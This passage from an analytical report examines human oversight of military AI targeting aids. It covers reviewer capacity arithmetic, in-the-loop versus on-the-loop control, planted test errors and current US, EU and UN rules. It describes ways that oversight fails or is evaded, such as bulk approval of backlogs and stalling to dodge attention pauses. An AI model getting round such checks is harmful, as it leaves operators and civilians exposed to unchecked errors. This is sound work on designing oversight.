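The Patriot shootdowns show that a trained person with the power to refuse can approve a machine's error, so requiring human approval does not guarantee that such errors will be caught.

Individual cases cannot show how often overreliance occurs. Suppose that 1 percent of 13,000 proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors, so thirteen wrong targets get through. If only 0.2 percent are wrong and reviewers catch half of them, thirteen still get through. The public would see the same number of mistaken strikes, although the reviewers in the first example were far better at finding errors. Telling these situations apart requires a count of the errors reviewers caught, which militaries rarely publish.

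The known cases are also an unusual sample, because a mistaken strike that kills many people is hard to hide, while a reviewer who removes a bad target attracts no attention. Successes become public mainly when the stakes are extraordinary. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false, and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. His decision shows that a person can overrule a machine under great pressure, but neither it nor the Patriot shootdowns can show how often operators usually catch a machine's errors.

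Cases are even weaker evidence about how to organise a team. The West Point experiment could compare cadets with the public because both groups did the same task, but no one can rerun the Patriot shootdowns with an extra operator. The causes of each accident only suggest what might have helped. A second Patriot operator looking at the same display would have seen the same wrong classification, and another reviewer of the Minab target using the same database would have found the same outdated entry. A reviewer with a recent satellite image might have noticed the school's outdoor play area, which was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

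## Designing human oversight for fast operations

A fast operation can produce recommendations faster than people can carefully check them. A simple calculation, using only invented numbers, shows how far this limits the benefit of adding reviewers.

### How much a reviewer can check

Suppose an aid issues 120 recommendations an hour, and 5 percent of them, or six, are wrong. Checking a recommendation takes three minutes and catches 80 percent of the errors, and nobody can tell in advance which recommendations need checking.

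One reviewer can check 20 recommendations an hour. On average, one of these is wrong, and the reviewer catches it four times in five. If the organisation approves the other 100 unchecked, it also approves the five errors among them, so 5.2 of the six errors pass. In general, if an aid issues *N* recommendations an hour, a share *e* of them are wrong, and reviewers make *k* checks that each catch a share *c* of errors, the number of errors that pass is

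*e* × (*N* − *c* × *k*)

as long as no recommendation gets more than one check.

| Arrangement | Recommendations processed per hour | Errors that pass per hour | Errors passed, as a share of recommendations processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, the rest approved | 120 | 5.2 | 4.3% |
| Two reviewers independently checking the same 20, the rest approved | 120 | 5.0 | 4.2% |
| Two reviewers splitting the queue, the rest approved | 120 | 4.4 | 3.7% |
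| One reviewer, aid slowed to half speed, the rest approved | 60 | 2.2 | 3.7% |
| Six reviewers splitting the queue | 120 | 1.2 | 1.0% |
| One reviewer, the rest held | 20 | 0.2 | 1.0% |

A second reviewer who repeats the first one's checks barely changes the result, because 100 recommendations still go through unchecked. A first check catches 80 percent of errors, while a repeat check catches 80 percent of the remaining 20 percent, or another 16 percent of the original errors. Repeat checks therefore make sense only when every recommendation has already been checked once, or when a mistake on a particular recommendation would be much worse than on the others.

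Halving the aid's speed lowers the share of errors as much as doubling the number of reviewers, but it also halves the output. Holding back recommendations until a reviewer has checked them lowers that share as much as hiring five more reviewers, but the organisation then processes only a sixth as many recommendations.

Reviewers could also work faster. One person spending 30 seconds on each recommendation could look at all 120. This would let fewer errors pass than carefully checking 20, as long as the quick look caught more than about 13 percent of errors. If it caught half, three would pass. But a reviewer who quickly checks the wrong thing, such as whether a target is a man, may catch almost none.

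Staff freed by an aid could do some of this checking. According to a West Point study by Kahn and colleagues, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Some of those 2,000 probably noticed errors while handling the information, so removing them may also have removed informal checks. If the comparison is right, a military could add 100 full-time reviewers to the 20 and still use 94 percent fewer people than before.

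### What happens to unchecked recommendations

An organisation has to decide whether a recommendation that nobody has checked goes ahead or waits. In debates about weapons, this is much of the difference between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that a weapon with a human in the loop attacks only targets that an operator has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets itself, but an operator supervises it and can intervene. If the operator is too busy to respond, only the weapon with a human on the loop attacks.

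The same equipment can often operate with a human either in the loop or on the loop. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must decide whether the drone attacks. So a military can sometimes change the default through its procedures, without buying a different weapon.

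Holding unchecked recommendations creates a backlog. In the example, the queue grows by 100 recommendations every hour, so after eight hours 800 are waiting, which is 40 hours of work for one reviewer. Unless commanders add reviewers, slow the aid or let old recommendations expire, they will be under pressure to approve the backlog in bulk.

An approval can also become outdated. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original approval would still let the swarm search the area for individual tanks. If approvals expired after a set time, or when the target changed, a person would have to decide again.

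### When waiting does more harm

Slower decisions can also lead to deaths. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster, President Trump argues that AI can protect troops and enable precise operations with less harm to civilians. If that is true of a particular aid, holding its recommendations for human review delays those benefits.

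The example shows how large the benefit of holding has to be. Of the 100 recommendations held each hour, 95 are correct and five are wrong. Holding them is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong recommendation does more than 19 times as much harm, on average, as delaying a correct one. For an aid that is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the threshold is

(1 − *e*) / *e*

so it rises to 99 if the aid is wrong only 1 percent of the time.

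Delaying a planned strike on an empty warehouse by a day may do almost no harm, while a mistaken strike can kill many civilians, so the harm from an error may be well over 19 times the harm from delay. For an air defence crew, a short delay can let a missile through, so the two harms may be similar. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide, less than the three minutes that a single check takes in the example.

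A uniform rule for human oversight would therefore work badly. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, proposes mandatory human verification of lethal actions, especially where civilians are likely to die. In air defence, that could delay a necessary shot or reduce verification to pressing a button. People can exercise more of their judgement beforehand, when they have more time, by testing how the system responds to friendly aircraft and limiting where and when it may fire without approval. However, these preparations cannot cover situations that nobody foresaw.

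Reviewers can also reject correct recommendations. If the reviewer in the example wrongly rejected 5 percent of them, 20 checks an hour would stop 0.8 errors and 0.95 correct recommendations. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, the check would be worthwhile if a wrong action did at least 1.2 times as much harm as losing a correct one.

Kahn and colleagues argue that rejecting good advice can be as harmful as following bad advice. They also cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcomes were the same. Officials who share this tendency may design oversight to prevent mistaken strikes without accounting for the deaths that a faster response would have prevented. The argument is strongest when an enemy determines the pace of operations, because commanders who choose the pace themselves can often avoid the trade-off by planning fewer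 strikes or assigning more reviewers.

### Making a second check independent

In the example, having a second reviewer check the same recommendations cuts the share of errors that get through from 20 to 4 percent if the two reviewers miss errors independently. If both miss the same errors because they use the same display, the share stays at 20 percent.

Giving the second reviewer separate data could prevent this. This is an inference from accidents and from how errors overlap, because the crew experiments did not compare pairs who shared data with pairs who did not. Separate data also takes time to find and helps only if it contains the missing fact.

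A second AI system may not provide an independent check on the first. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which AI systems with shared designs leave commanders less able to recognise surprise and deception. An enemy who learns how to fool one such system might be able to fool the others.

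Cymek's experiments on shared checking provide some support for hiding the first reviewer's verdict and for giving reviewers individual feedback. The experiments used civilian volunteers and artificial tasks, so the size of the effect in a command post is unknown. When verdicts are hidden, reviewers can still talk after each has recorded an answer.

Individual feedback depends on good records. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose that commanders keep written accounts of their reasoning and records of possible bias. Mackiewicz proposes reports after each operation and independent boards to investigate AI failures. Neither article tests its proposals. The boards would also need records of errors that reviewers caught, not only of failures.

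### Planted test errors

In war, an organisation may never learn which recommendations were wrong. It can still test whether its reviewers catch errors by giving them recommendations it knows are wrong. Many airports do something similar with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then shows screeners whether they spotted the weapons.

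Planted errors may also help people find real ones, because people often miss things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

In further experiments that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. Rarity had mainly made people less willing to report a target, rather than less able to see one. Practice that makes people more willing to report targets can also produce more false alarms. For someone reviewing AI advice, a false alarm would mean rejecting a correct recommendation.

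These experiments support bursts of practice more directly than occasional tests during live work. Participants also searched images without an aid, so we can only infer that planted errors make people better at questioning an AI's advice, although research on training with automation failures also suggests this.

There is a stronger case for using planted errors to measure how well reviewers catch errors. In the example, one test an hour would use one of the reviewer's 20 checks and let about 0.04 more real errors pass. If a reviewer caught 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true catch rate would be about 58 to 92 percent. With 80 of 100 caught, it would be about 71 to 87 percent. Occasional tests can therefore detect a reviewer who approves nearly everything, but detecting a small decline would take weeks of tests or pooled results.

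The errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble the aid's real errors, such as an outdated building record or a cargo description that no source supports. If they look artificial, reviewers can learn to spot them without getting better at finding real ones. In a targeting system, the software must also withdraw each planted target after the reviewer decides, whatever the decision, so that nobody acts on it.

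Wrong recommendations test only for commission errors. To measure omission errors, an organisation could run a simulated event, suppress the aid's alert and record whether anyone notices. This test is safer in an exercise than in live operations, where it could distract people from a real threat.

### Choosing what to check

The example assumed that nobody could tell which recommendations needed checking. If the reviewer could select twice as well as chance, so that the 20 they checked contained two errors instead of one, they would catch 1.6 an hour, as many as two reviewers choosing at random.

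A system could flag a recommendation for checking when the data are old, confidence is low or sources conflict. The work of Berger and colleagues gives some support for checking cases where a human and an AI disagree, but their procedure requires a human to judge every case unaided, which a fast operation may not have time for.

If operators checked only the recommendations that the aid rated low-confidence, they would miss the errors it rated high-confidence. Also checking a few recommendations at random would catch some of these errors and show how often the aid's high-confidence recommendations are wrong.

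An organisation can also choose which recommendations to check by how much harm a mistake would do. If 12 of the 120 recommendations made each hour could kill many civilians, a reviewer who can do 20 checks an hour could check all 12 and have eight checks left. Two reviewers could each check all 12 independently and have 16 checks left between them. Two reviewers are therefore enough to apply a two-person rule to the most dangerous decisions, but applying it to every decision would take 12 reviewers.

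Software can compare recommendations with their sources without using reviewers' time. It could flag a target whose file is several years old, or an intelligence claim that appears in none of the reports cited for it. If it caught a third of the errors in the example, it would stop two an hour, which is more than two reviewers catch. That benefit is hypothetical, as is that of the rechecks Palantir has added to Maven. If the software also flagged 30 correct recommendations an hour, one reviewer could not examine all the flags, and staff might start dismissing the flags.

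Totals can reveal a fault that is hard to see in any single case. Kahn and colleagues' review of automation bias includes the example of a faulty accounting system at the British Post Office that led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Hundreds of them were unlikely to have become thieves, so the number of accusations was itself a reason to examine the system. A sudden rise in recommended targets could likewise prompt a military to check its automated aid before anyone finds a specific error.

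### Authority to stop

A reviewer who finds an error has to be able to stop the action in time, as officials did when they halted the boarding of the Chinese ship. The evidence for this is a single case, not an experiment.

Reviewers who can only reject individual recommendations cannot control how quickly new ones arrive. Someone also needs the authority to slow or pause the aid when the backlog grows or reviewers start missing errors planted to test them. If that person's superiors judge them by the number of targets processed, they have a reason not to use that authority.

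Some systems can restrict their own use when people stop paying attention. In 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars after the US road safety regulator found that the design of its Autopilot driver assistance did not keep drivers engaged enough. Tesla's software update added more prominent alerts and suspended automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In 2024 the regulator opened an investigation into the update, and Kahn and colleagues judged that it was not yet clear how effective the update was. A similar rule could pause a targeting aid when its users approve recommendations too quickly. But a pause would be dangerous in an air defence system under attack, and users could avoid it by waiting a few seconds before each approval, still without checking anything.

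### What the rules require

Four sets of rules and proposals address human oversight of this kind, but they differ in their scope and legal force.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most specific about overreliance, but the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Companies must design high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

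The Act set most of these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. The two-person rule resembles an independent check, but its value will depend on whether the two people have information beyond the same pair of photographs.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) covers armed forces but is not legally binding. By October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed it, according to Kahn and colleagues. The declaration calls on states to train people who use or approve the use of military AI, so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Judging by Skitka's results, such training would mainly reduce commission errors.

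A UN expert group on autonomous weapons went a little further in a draft text of May 2025, which called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". To detect that bias, a state would need something like planted errors. The UN had aimed to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, but Just Security reported in mid-2026 that countries still disagreed over how to define them.

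The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This phrase has no agreed definition, and it does not mean constant control. In 2016 US diplomats told the United Nations that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. The directive does, however, require a weapon to stop or ask for further input if it cannot complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended.

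Officials have described the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had pointed out that the 2012 version did not require this. The 2023 version still allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the use of waivers and noted that the directive does not cover the CIA. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of waivers, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

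For overreliance, the larger gap is that the directive regulates weapons but not aids such as Maven, which help people decide what to attack. A missile that can hit only the target an operator selected counts as semi-autonomous, whether the operator studied the evidence for an hour or approved an AI's suggestion in seconds. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole process from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

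The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September without a widely reported new version. The memorandum requires training on AI's capabilities and limits but does not mention automation bias.

In the same month, a Senate committee approved stricter rules as part of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rules would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, manual fail-safes, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would also have to record system failures and near misses. If near misses included wrong recommendations that reviewers rejected, these records could provide evidence of caught errors, which public accounts of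 real operations lack.

The committee approved these rules, but they will take effect only if the bill is enacted and the text agreed by negotiators contains them. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released that text on 8 December.

None of the provisions described here sets a minimum time for checking a recommendation, limits how many one reviewer may handle, or requires militaries to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. An organisation could satisfy most of them by providing a trained reviewer and a stop button, even if the reviewer received far more recommendations than they could check.

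Enforcement is uncertain too. The Senate committee's draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to confirm that systems work under realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association reported that this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In October, a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's existing AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).
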